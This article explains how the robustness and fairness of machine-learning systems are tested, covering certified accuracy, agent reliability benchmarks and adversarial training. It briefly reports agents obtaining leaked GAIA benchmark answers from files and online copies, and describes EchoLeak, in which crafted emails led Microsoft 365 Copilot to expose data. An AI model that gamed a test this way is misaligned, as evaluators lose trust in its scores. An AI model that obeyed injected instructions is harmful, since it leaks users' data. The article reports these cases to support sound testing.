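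Such tests take little work because nobody has to label the data. But the always-benign classifier would pass them all, so checking the minimum level of accuracy requires a separate test with labelled data.

A system that passes 300 random tests in a row could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%. In general, after a run of tests with no failures, the rate could be as high as about 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million tests.

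For failures this rare, the draft refers to simulations that search for them. One technique, multilevel splitting, starts with random inputs, keeps those that come closest to a failure, varies them slightly and repeats. If one input in ten gets through each of six stages, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the tester has needed far fewer than a million inputs. The estimate depends on a good measure of how close an input is to failing, and it does not rule out other kinds of failure.

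### Comparing models with different accuracy

The performance drop can mislead researchers who want to know which training method makes models more robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift with one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses more accuracy but is still more accurate on the shifted data, which may be entirely due to its higher starting accuracy.

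They therefore compare each model with what ordinary models of the same accuracy achieve. If β(x) is the typical accuracy under the shift for models that score x on the normal test, then

effective robustness = A₁ − β(A₀).

To estimate β, they measured the accuracy of 78 ordinary models on both tests, rescaled the percentages, and fitted a line through the results. Suppose someone did this for lesion classifiers and found that those with 93% accuracy on the usual camera typically reach 86% on the blurrier one. The classifier that reaches 88% would then have an effective robustness of two percentage points.

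This helps a developer decide whether a training method is worth using, but it is a poor basis for a contract. The classifier still loses five points at B, however well it compares with others. The value also depends on which ordinary models are used for comparison, so a supplier could make it look better by choosing weak ones.

A method can also improve a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy under the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which is the model's accuracy under the shift with the method minus its accuracy without it. On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. For models of one common design, ResNet50, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. These models lost less accuracy under the shift than their original accuracy predicted, but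 an ordinary ResNet50 would still have classified more of the changed frames correctly.

The main experiments used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard test of image classifiers. Researchers had built several robustness tests based on it. ImageNet-C added artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to the photographs. For ImageNetV2, another team collected new photographs by imitating the original procedure. All 78 ordinary models scored lower on the new photographs, although people classified both sets about equally well. A later collection, WILDS, gathered examples of how data varies in practical applications, such as tissue images from different hospitals.

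Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial corruptions was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped, but it didn't always work. Among the more accurate models, the highest effective robustness on the re-collected photographs was 2.1 points, while one model trained on 300 million images scored −0.23.

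The models behind these results date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores should not be used as estimates for current classifiers. The weak link between robustness to artificial changes and robustness to natural ones is still a good reason for B to test with photographs from its own cameras. More recent work has turned to language models that carry out tasks, which need different tests.

### The worst case within a limit

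An average over typical photographs is the wrong measure when someone may alter the input on purpose. The tester then wants to know how many cases the model gets right whatever the attacker does, within a stated limit. For n test photographs xᵢ with labels yᵢ, the worst-case accuracy is

A_worst(ε) = (1/n) × the number of i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every change δ of size at most ε.

A photograph counts towards the worst-case figure only if no permitted change can produce a wrong label. The result depends on how the tester measures the size of a change. Tocchetti and colleagues describe three common ways. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the image, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and the L0 distance is the number of values that differ. A small sticker on a photograph has a small L0 distance but may have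 a large L∞ distance, while faint noise over the whole image has a large L0 distance and a small L∞ distance. A worst-case figure therefore needs to be reported with both the size limit and the type of distance used.

Nobody can try every permitted change, so testers use an attack, a program that searches for changes that cause errors. An attack can miss some. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack can only bring it down. A mathematical guarantee gives a lower limit, because it counts only the photographs for which a proof rules out every permitted change. For the same model and the same limit ε,

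certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

If a classifier gets 70% of photographs right under attack and is guaranteed to get at least 49% right, its worst-case accuracy lies between the two. A buyer who fears attackers should base the pass mark on the lower figure.

### A guaranteed radius from added noise

Randomised smoothing is a practical way to obtain such a guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed it exactly in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. An attacker's small change shifts every noisy copy slightly, but most still look like copies that noise alone could have produced from the original photograph. The most common label can therefore change only if the shift is large enough.

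Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label on a noisy copy and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The output cannot change as long as the L2 size of the attacker's change is below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

R is called the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose σ = 0.5, and the model classifies 90% of the noisy copies as malignant and 10% as benign. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

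The formula gives the radius for the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that label 90% of the noisy copies malignant. Cohen and colleagues prove that this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For this classifier, a change of size s reduces the probability of "malignant" from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), where Φ converts a position back into a probability. The probability reaches one half when s = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), which is again 0.64. Every other classifier with the same probabilities withstands a change at least this large, and no formula that uses only these probabilities can guarantee a larger radius.

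In practice, the tester has to estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies and use a cautious value. If 900 of 1,000 copies are classified as malignant, the true probability could plausibly be as low as 0.88, so the radius shrinks to about 0.6.

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one value by 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by about five levels each. If the change is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each value can change by less than half a level. A blurrier camera can easily change a photograph by more than this. Even a change of five levels in every value has an L2 size of 7.6, more than ten times the radius. The guarantee therefore helps against attackers who make small changes, but gives little assurance about how the system will perform with new equipment.

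The noise also reduces ordinary accuracy. In 2019, the best smoothed ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49%, and classified 67% of photographs correctly when there was no attack. For a radius of 2, the figures were 19% and 57%. Stronger noise makes larger radii possible but hides details used to classify the image. The guarantee covers only the smoothed system, so it does not apply if a supplier sells the original classifier instead. The proof shows only that the output will not change, so a guaranteed output can still be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct labels.

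### Rewording, repeated runs and failing tools

Pixel distances do not carry over well to language. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, and a completely different sentence can have the same meaning. Testers therefore reword requests in ways that should not affect the answer and check whether the system still succeeds.

The task is harder for agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a booking system. Tools can fail, and the same request can lead to different actions on different days. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and work with files, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at an airline.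 Other researchers had found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, so the study used only the remaining 26.

For each kind of change, robustness is the accuracy with the change divided by the accuracy without it, capped at 1. By this measure, the drop from 93% to 88% in the camera example gives 88/93 = 0.95. For repeated runs, the study used outcome consistency, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. This is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. With five runs, a single failure already reduces it to 0.36. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores:

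| Test | What the testers did | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Gave each task in five new wordings, with typing errors and abbreviations | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Changed formats | Renamed data fields and rewrote dates and times | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Failing tools | Triggered a fault, such as a timeout, in 20% of calls to tools | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Repeated runs | Ran each task five times without changes | 0.55 to 0.87 (outcome consistency) |

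Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but differed more in how they handled rewording. Rewording lowered performance more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and build on the wrong result, whereas the airline's system permits only a few kinds of action. Over the two years of releases, accuracy rose much faster than a combined score for consistency, robustness and the agents' ability to predict their own failures.

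Agents, like classifiers, need a minimum level of performance as well as a robustness score. The agent with the best rewording score, 0.96, completed only 50.3% of the tasks under normal conditions. Another agent scored 0.90 but completed 80.0%, so it probably did far better on the reworded tasks. The least accurate agent completed only 16.7% of tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.80, largely because it failed consistently.

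The good scores for failing tools deserve some caution. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the faults would remain after the retries, and since faults start in 20% of calls, the agent would see one in about 2% of calls. In a task with ten calls, it would meet a fault 19% of the time, compared with 89% if every fault reached it. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the agents met far fewer faults than the 20% figure suggests.

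Reworded tasks also need checking, because rewording can make a task easier. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A published rewording mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. A person should read the new versions, or at least a sample, before anyone treats them as equivalent to the originals.

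The airline test is also small, with only 26 tasks. If an agent normally completes 21 of them but consistently fails one of those after rewording, its score falls from 1.00 to 0.95. The study used a single set of surrounding software for each benchmark, and other software could produce different results.

Repeated runs matter most when an agent works without supervision. If it completes a task 90% of the time and the runs are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To have a 90% chance of eight successes in a row, it would need a success rate of 98.7% per run. An agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth also averages 90%, but it succeeds eight times in a row on 90% of its tasks. Its operator can identify the task it fails and give it to a person, which is impossible if failures are random.

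Five runs are too few to establish a high success rate for one task. An agent that succeeds only 55% of the time will succeed in all five runs about once in 20 attempts. The study set the models to choose the most likely next word wherever the provider allowed it, which removes a major source of variation. Agents that run with more randomness in practice may be less consistent than these scores suggest.

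People disagree about how much such inconsistency will matter as accuracy rises. In *New Paper*, their summary of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether people will tolerate unpredictable failures once these become rare enough. They think high-stakes autonomous work would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before people tolerated its failures, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. A lower pass mark can be reasonable where a person reviews each result before it takes effect.

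The study covers accidental changes but not attacks. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which specially written emails could expose sensitive data without any action by the user. Microsoft has fixed it. Qi and colleagues recommend checking an agent's intermediate steps as well as its final result, because an agent can complete a task correctly and still break a rule on the way. For example, a test of B's booking agent should also record whether the agent opened the wrong patient's file.

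### Common errors

Test data can also leak into training in less obvious ways than through repeated use of the same test set. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of developers who fill in missing values using the training and test data together. In a robustness test, if only the normal photographs leak, A₀ is too high and the drop looks larger than it is. If the photographs from the new camera leak, A₁ is too high and the drop looks smaller. To avoid this, the tester should keep all photographs of one patient in either the training data or the test data, and test on photographs that the supplier has never seen.

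Agents can find leaked answers by themselves. While checking its tests, Princeton University's team found three ways agents could get the GAIA answers. Some answers were in a file the agent could open, folder names revealed which benchmark it was working on, and copies of the answers were online. In many cases, an agent had gone straight to an online copy. The team has since closed all three routes. Such a leak could also inflate a rewording score, because an answer the agent looks up stays the same however the question is phrased.

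Testing with weak attacks is another common fault. If Finlayson and colleagues had attacked their skin-lesion model only with images altered to fool a separate model, they would have greatly overestimated its worst-case accuracy. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. An attack also has to suit the defence. If a supplier adds a filter that removes faint noise, the tester should use an attack designed to get past that filter.

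Old software makes this error more likely. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 free tools for testing robustness. Only five had received changes to their main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Another 22 had not, and the owner of the remaining one had closed it to changes. The inactive tools included CleverHans, a well-known attack library with over 6,400 "stars" from users. An inactive tool may still work, but it may lack recent attacks. A test report should therefore name the tool, its version, the attack and its settings, so that a buyer can judge how hard the tester tried.

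A supplier can also choose the most flattering measure after seeing the results. It could report the camera test in any of these ways:

| Statement about the same test | Figure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy fell | by 5 points |
| The classifier kept this share of its accuracy | 95% |
| The number of errors rose | by 71%, from 7 to 12 in every 100 photographs |

All three are correct, but the second sounds much better than the third. The choice can matter even more with agents. An agent that completes a task half the time has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent runs, but only a 0.4% chance of succeeding in all eight. The higher figure is relevant if a person can pick out the one good result, as with a computer program that either passes or fails its checks. It is useless for an agent that books appointments, because the first attempt counts.

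Averages can hide a weakness in the same way. One agent on the Princeton list has an overall robustness score of 0.94, the average of 1.00 for failing tools, 0.98 for changed formats and 0.84 for reworded requests. Anyone who expects users to phrase requests in their own words should set a separate pass mark for rewording.

ISO/IEC's draft suggests that a model whose outputs are more certain may be more robust. But a model can give wrong outputs with high certainty, as the skin-lesion model did under attack, so certainty alone cannot justify a pass. The draft also covers two other families of measures, which estimate how far apart the classes lie or how sharply the outputs curve, but it recommends them only for comparing models, not for deciding whether a single model passes.

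Even a sensible measure can contain a mistake. The first version of the outcome-consistency score gave zero to every task on which the agent's runs did not all agree, so four successes in five scored the same as three in five. Four readers noticed the error, and Rabanser and colleagues corrected the formula. They had chosen their measures before running the experiments, which kept them from picking those that supported their argument, but others could find the error only because the formula was published.

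## Checking robustness for each group of people

As earlier examples showed, overall accuracy can fall when the mix of patients changes, even if the lesion classifier is as good for each patient as before. A fairness gap causes this robustness problem. Overall accuracy can also stay fairly steady while the classifier gets much worse for a small group, and hospital B can find that failure only by testing each group.

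### When only the mix of patients changes

Let a_L and a_D be the classifier's accuracy for patients with lighter and darker skin, and let s be the share of patients with darker skin. Overall accuracy is then

A(s) = (1 − s) · a_L + s · a_D.

If the share changes from s₀ to s₁ and nothing else changes, subtracting one accuracy from the other gives

A(s₀) − A(s₁) = (a_L − a_D) · (s₁ − s₀).

The drop in overall accuracy equals the accuracy gap times the change in the share of patients with darker skin. Suppose that share is 10% at A and 40% at B. The gap is ten points, so accuracy falls by 10 × 0.3 = 3 points, from 93% to 90%. If there were no gap, changing the mix of patients would not affect overall accuracy. Halving the gap would halve the drop, so here narrowing the gap improves both fairness and robustness.

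The formula assumes that accuracy within each group is the same at both hospitals. This may be false if, say, patients with darker skin are older at B than at A. The group shares in the formula also have to match the target. If the target is the share of cancers found, the formula must use each group's share of the cancers, which can differ from its share of the patients.

In ISO/IEC's speech recogniser example, the share of men among the speakers rises from 50% to 80%. The draft gives no accuracy figures, but suppose the recogniser gets 95% of words right for men and 91% for women. Its overall score would rise from 93% to 94.2%. A test that checks only for a drop in the score would pass the recogniser, although it works no better for women. To find the gap by changing the mix of speakers, the tester would also have to try a mix with more women.

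Overall accuracy is lowest when the mix consists entirely of the group for which the model is least accurate. Accuracy for that group, called worst-group accuracy, is therefore a lower limit on overall accuracy for any mix of the same groups. For the lesion classifier, this limit is 84%.

### A camera test that hides a failure

The classifier passed the earlier test of a blurrier camera because its overall accuracy fell by five points and the limit was six. The same results look different when B separates the groups:

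| Patients | Usual camera | Blurrier camera | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin (90% of photographs) | 94% | 90% | 4 points |
| Darker skin (10% of photographs) | 84% | 70% | 14 points |
| All | 93% | 88% | 5 points |

For patients with darker skin, the error rate almost doubles, from 16% to 30%. Yet this adds only 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 points to the overall drop in accuracy. If accuracy had stayed the same for the other patients, it could have fallen by almost 60 points for this group without exceeding the six-point limit.

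The test used A's mix of patients. If 40% of patients had darker skin, accuracy with the blurrier camera would be 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%, which is 11 points below A's figure. The change in the mix accounts for three of those points and the camera for eight.

Draft 24029-3 requires testers to compare robustness in each part of the domain of use with a threshold for that part, so B can set a limit for each group. The draft classifies comparing groups under the same conditions as analysing performance, not robustness, so comparing 84% with 94% is performance analysis, while comparing 84% with 70% is a robustness test. B needs both comparisons, just as a robustness claim needs both a minimum level and a tolerance.

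Narrowing the domain of use to exclude such a group creates a tension between robustness and fairness, as Sanderson, Douglas and Lu note in *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023).

The smaller a group's share of the test photographs, the larger the test must be to measure robustness for that group. With 10,000 photographs per camera, 1,000 show darker skin, and the 14-point drop has a margin of error of 3.6 points. With 500 photographs, only 50 show darker skin, and the margin is 16 points, so the test could not show that the classifier had got worse for this group. If the measured drop were four points, B would need about 2,800 photographs of darker skin per camera to show that the true drop was below six. Since finding that many by chance would take 28,000 of A's patients, B should instead collect extra photographs from this group, then weight each group by its real share when it calculates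 overall accuracy.

The result also depends on how B draws the groups. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) tested four models on patients sorted into three skin-tone groups, then into six. The accuracy gaps between the best and worst groups ranged from 4.1 to 8.1 points with three groups, and from 8.6 to 11.5 with six. Some of this increase is arithmetic, because a broad group's accuracy is an average of its parts, so splitting it can only widen the gap. Smaller groups also have noisier results. But the wider gap can also reflect real differences in accuracy between the smaller groups.

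Combinations of characteristics matter for the same reason. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit *Gender Shades*, described in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), found that commercial programs for classifying gender from faces were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for more than 30% of darker-skinned women. A test by skin tone alone would have averaged the results for those women with the results for darker-skinned men.

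### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss (the penalty for wrong outputs), so a group with few training cases has little influence on the model. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) lists such under-representation among the causes of worse performance. A developer can collect more cases from the group or, where that is not enough, change what training minimises.

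Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

minimise over θ: max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g],

where θ stands for the model's internal numbers and ℓ for the loss. This is the same as preparing for the worst mix of groups, since that mix always consists of a single group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train the model as follows:

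1. Give every group a weight, equal at the start.
2. Take a training case and calculate the model's loss on it.
3. Multiply the weight of that case's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that case, with a larger adjustment if its group has a larger weight. Then return to step 2.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, and η = 1. The loss is 0.2 on a case from the first group and 0.8 on a case from the second. After both cases, the weights are about 0.35 and 0.65. The model now learns more from the second group, until that group's loss falls and its weight stops rising.

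Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with a misleading shortcut in the data. In the first, the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land. In the second, it had to recognise hair colour, and blond men were rare. In the third, it had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and words such as "never" were a common sign of contradiction.

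| Task | Average accuracy: ordinary training | Average accuracy: group DRO | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| Sentences | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

These gains depended on keeping the models from fitting the training data perfectly. Large neural networks can get almost every training case right, including those of the smallest group. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. Worst-group accuracy for hair colour was then 41.1% with both group DRO and ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on large internal numbers, group DRO reached 86.7%, while ordinary training with the same penalty reached 37.8%. Stopping training early also worked.

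Small groups remained the hardest to generalise to. In the bird task, even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Adding to each group's loss an allowance proportional to 1/√n, where n is the group's number of training cases, raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

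A simpler method, drawing training cases equally often from each group, came within six percentage points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy on birds and hair colour, but did worse than ordinary training on the sentences. A developer should probably try it first because it is easy to use, but cannot assume that it will work.

Group DRO protects only the groups that someone has defined, and it requires a group label for every training case. If the developer uses three skin-tone groups, the method does not protect a small subgroup within one of them. The 2025 skin-tone study therefore treats skin tone as a continuous quantity, and reports more stable gains in fairness. The method's robustness also does not extend to a new camera. Training on A's photographs prepares the model for other mixes of A's groups, but blur changes the photographs within each group.

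### Protecting groups without knowing who is in them

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a version that needs no group labels, only a guess at the size α of the smallest group. It considers every way of reweighting the data up to a limit, r = (1/α − 1)², that is large enough to include any group of at least that size. For α = 0.1, r is 81. In practice, training ignores cases whose loss is below a cut-off η and minimises the average of

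(loss − η)²

over the rest, with ignored cases counted as zero. (This η is not the step size above.) A case that exceeds the cut-off by 0.3 contributes nine times as much as one that exceeds it by 0.1, so the model concentrates on badly served cases, whichever group they belong to.

They tried this on a program that suggests the next word, trained on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and some in Standard American English. About 1,000 people each copied out ten tweets in one of the two dialects with the program's help. In a simulation based on their answers, median satisfaction with the program for African-American English rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. However, the participants were paid workers assigned to a dialect they did not necessarily speak. They were also concerned that badly served users may leave and supply less data for the next model, which can widen the gap after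 deployment.

This method has a serious weakness when the target is accuracy. The classifier is wrong on 12% of photographs from the blurrier camera, so someone could pick out a "group" of 10% of patients that contains only errors and has zero accuracy. We therefore learn little about any real group from the worst case over all possible groups. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions, because the cases it protects may not match the groups that suffer discrimination. They also note that mislabelled cases have high losses and can look like a minority. For a cancer test, B should insist on results for named groups.

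### Similar people, similar outputs

Individual fairness and robustness to small changes can have the same mathematical form. If f(x) is the malignancy score for input x and d measures how far apart two inputs are, both can require

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

The constant L limits how fast the score can change as the input changes. Suppose L = 0.5, a photograph scores 0.80, and the classifier labels everything above 0.50 malignant. The score must fall by at least 0.30 to flip the label, so the photograph must change by at least 0.30/0.5 = 0.6. Draft 24029-3 mentions a test that estimates L near a given input for this purpose.

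The two requirements use different measures of distance. In a robustness test, d is usually the size of a change in pixel values. Two photographs of the same lesion on lighter and darker skin differ in almost every pixel, so the limit would allow them very different scores. For fairness, the distance between these photographs should be close to zero. A classifier can therefore be very stable under small pixel changes and still give similar patients different scores.

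Testers can avoid defining a distance by making pairs of inputs that should receive the same answer. HELM, Stanford University's benchmark for language models, rewrites test questions, for example from Standard American English into African-American English or with different gendered words, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Most test questions have no record of who wrote them, so HELM cannot simply compare accuracy between groups of writers. Instead, it compares accuracy on the original and rewritten questions, which have roughly the same topic and difficulty. In robustness terms, the dialect is the modifier and accuracy is the target.

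Developers can use the same idea in training. Sanderson and colleagues report that making text classifiers robust to chosen word substitutions, such as those that change gender, can improve both individual and group fairness. HELM's method complements results from real users but cannot replace them, because rules for rewriting text only imitate a dialect, and people from different groups may also ask about different things. Some substitutions also change the right answer. For example, a question about abdominal pain may call for a pregnancy test if the patient is a woman.

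*CAMEO* (2026) applies something similar to photographs of skin conditions. It places lesions on backgrounds with different skin tones during training, so the model relies less on the background. This also helped against weak attacks. Under a small adversarial change, the comparison model with the highest accuracy on unaltered images fell from 84.8% to 8.5%, while the most resilient CAMEO model got 27.2% right. The test had only 342 images, and 27.2% is far too low for a clinic, but the result suggests that a measure meant to improve fairness can also improve robustness if both problems come from the same shortcut.

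### How adversarial training can widen gaps

Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to make it err, can have the opposite effect. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with equal numbers of each. They trained one model normally and another on images in which an attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The error rates for the two hardest and two easiest classes were:

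| Class | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 32.8% and 33.8% for cats without an attack.) Under attack, the ordinary model got every image wrong, so adversarial training protected all four classes to some extent. It protected the cat class least and lowered that class's accuracy on normal images the most. The pattern also appeared with another dataset and with randomised smoothing, the method that produces a certified radius.

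Errors roughly tripled for both cats and cars, so the gap could have widened simply because adversarial training makes a model worse overall. Xu and colleagues tested this explanation with a simplified problem in which one class is more spread out than the other. In a version with a single measurement, suppose the easy class centres on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, the hard class centres on +2 with a standard deviation of 2, and an attacker can move any case by 1 towards the other class. Adversarial training then places the boundary as if the centres were −1 and +1. Cases of the easy class are densely packed near the middle, so the best boundary moves away from them, from −0.34 to +0.24.

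| Error rate | Easy class | Hard class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 4.9% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Adversarial training, no attack | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |
| Ordinary training, under attack | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Adversarial training, under attack | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

The training lowers average error under attack, as intended. But only the easy class improves, and the hard class does worse with or without an attack. A general loss of accuracy therefore cannot explain the difference between the classes.

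Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, found the same effect in real image classifiers when they strengthened the attacks used in training. When they raised the largest allowed change from 4 to 16 brightness levels, a ResNet50 model's average accuracy under a simple attack of 16 levels rose from 28.9% to 41.3%. Accuracy rose from 34.2% to 62.4% for ships, but fell from 12.0% to 7.8% for cats and from 17.5% to 13.7% for deer.

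Ma and colleagues measure the disparity by the variance of accuracy between classes, which grew in all their tests. Some of this growth is unavoidable as models improve, because classes cannot differ much when accuracy is close to zero in all of them. Against a stronger attack, for example, the model with the weakest training got only 3.3% of images right. The falling figures for cats and deer are better evidence of harm than the growth in variance.

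*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) adds that ordinary models also have gaps between classes, which adversarial training tends to increase. It points out that an attacker can target the weakest class, so the average across classes overstates how safe the system is.

A more recent audit shows that conclusions about inequality depend heavily on how it is measured. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) calculated a certified robustness score for each class in 17 models trained on CIFAR-10. Cats were the weakest class in 13 models and dogs in the other four. Models with higher average scores had larger differences between their best and worst classes, which the researchers interpret as a conflict between robustness and fairness.

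Its detailed results are less discouraging. Inequality relative to the average tended to be lower in the models that did best against attacks. The model with the smallest difference, 0.11, scored 0.047 for its worst class and 0.158 for its best. The model with the largest difference, 0.43, scored 0.218 for its worst class, cats, which was more certified protection than any class had in the more equal model. A buyer who chose by the smallest difference would get a model that protects every class badly. B should first set a minimum for the worst-off class or group, and only then look at the difference.

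### What the remedies achieve

In their own remedy, Xu and colleagues start with an adversarially trained model and regularly measure its error on each class using separate data. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a set margin, such as five points, they give that class more weight in training or use stronger attacks on its images. With both adjustments, the worst class's error under attack fell from 82.7% to 69.5%, and its error on normal images from 33.8% to 26.8%. Average error on normal images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%, while average error under attack fell from 56.4% to 52.7%.

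*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) objects that this remedy harms the other classes and lowers overall accuracy with and without attacks. The figures above support the objection for normal images but not for attacked ones. When Xu and colleagues gave extra weight to resisting attacks on images of deer, the model became more stable on those images but made more errors on normal deer images. Using stronger attacks on deer images during training avoided this trade-off.

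Later methods are variations on the same ideas. Ma and colleagues penalise the variance between classes. *DAFA* (2024) sets the weight and attack strength for each class according to how similar it is to other classes, since cats are easier to confuse with dogs than with ships. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) applies distributionally robust optimisation, with classes in place of groups of people. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) targets the table of which classes the model confuses under attack, and *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) trains on graded labels instead of all-or-nothing ones. The number of methods suggests that none has solved the problem.

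The evidence is more mixed for groups of people. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) measures the difference between groups in the share of positive outputs. In two comparisons, adversarial training improved accuracy under attack by 7.8 and 11.5 points. It also removed 86% and 90% of the extra difference that the attack had caused in an ordinary model. Robustness therefore protected fairness against attackers in these comparisons, but it did not necessarily reduce the difference that existed before any attack.

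Limiting that difference during training cut it by about half compared with adversarial training alone, but also reduced the accuracy gain by 4.6 and 3.1 points. The paper also warns that enforcing equal shares of positive outputs can shift the error rates, which matter more for a cancer test.

An attacker may also want to cause unfairness. *To Be Robust and to Be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023) studies attacks on fairness alongside attacks on accuracy. Someone who altered only photographs of darker skin could greatly harm those patients while lowering A's overall accuracy by at most 8.4 points, because correct answers for that group contribute only that much to the total. Average accuracy under attack would therefore be a poor test for such attacks.

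Developers cannot assume that improving one quality will improve the others. In *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo (2026) studied models that several organisations train together without pooling their data. An organisation's contribution to accuracy was largely unrelated to its contributions to fairness, tolerance of noise and resistance to attacks. For example, a hospital's data may make the shared model more accurate but no fairer, or even less fair.

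### When gaps between classes concern people

In most of the experiments on adversarial training, a class is a kind of answer, such as "cat" or "ship". A group of people usually includes cases with every answer. For example, patients with darker skin have both malignant and benign lesions. A gap between classes means that the lesion classifier misses cancers at a different rate than it raises false alarms. It does not by itself mean that one group of patients fares worse.

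Sanderson and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect as a loss of group fairness, even with data balanced across the classes. That step needs a further argument, which is available in some cases:

- **Each class may be a person.** In face identification, the system's answer is someone's identity. If adversarial training makes some identities harder to recognise, and these belong mostly to one ethnic group, a gap between classes becomes a gap between groups. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.
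- **A class may consist of people.** If a car's vision system protects "vehicle" better than "pedestrian", pedestrians bear the risk.
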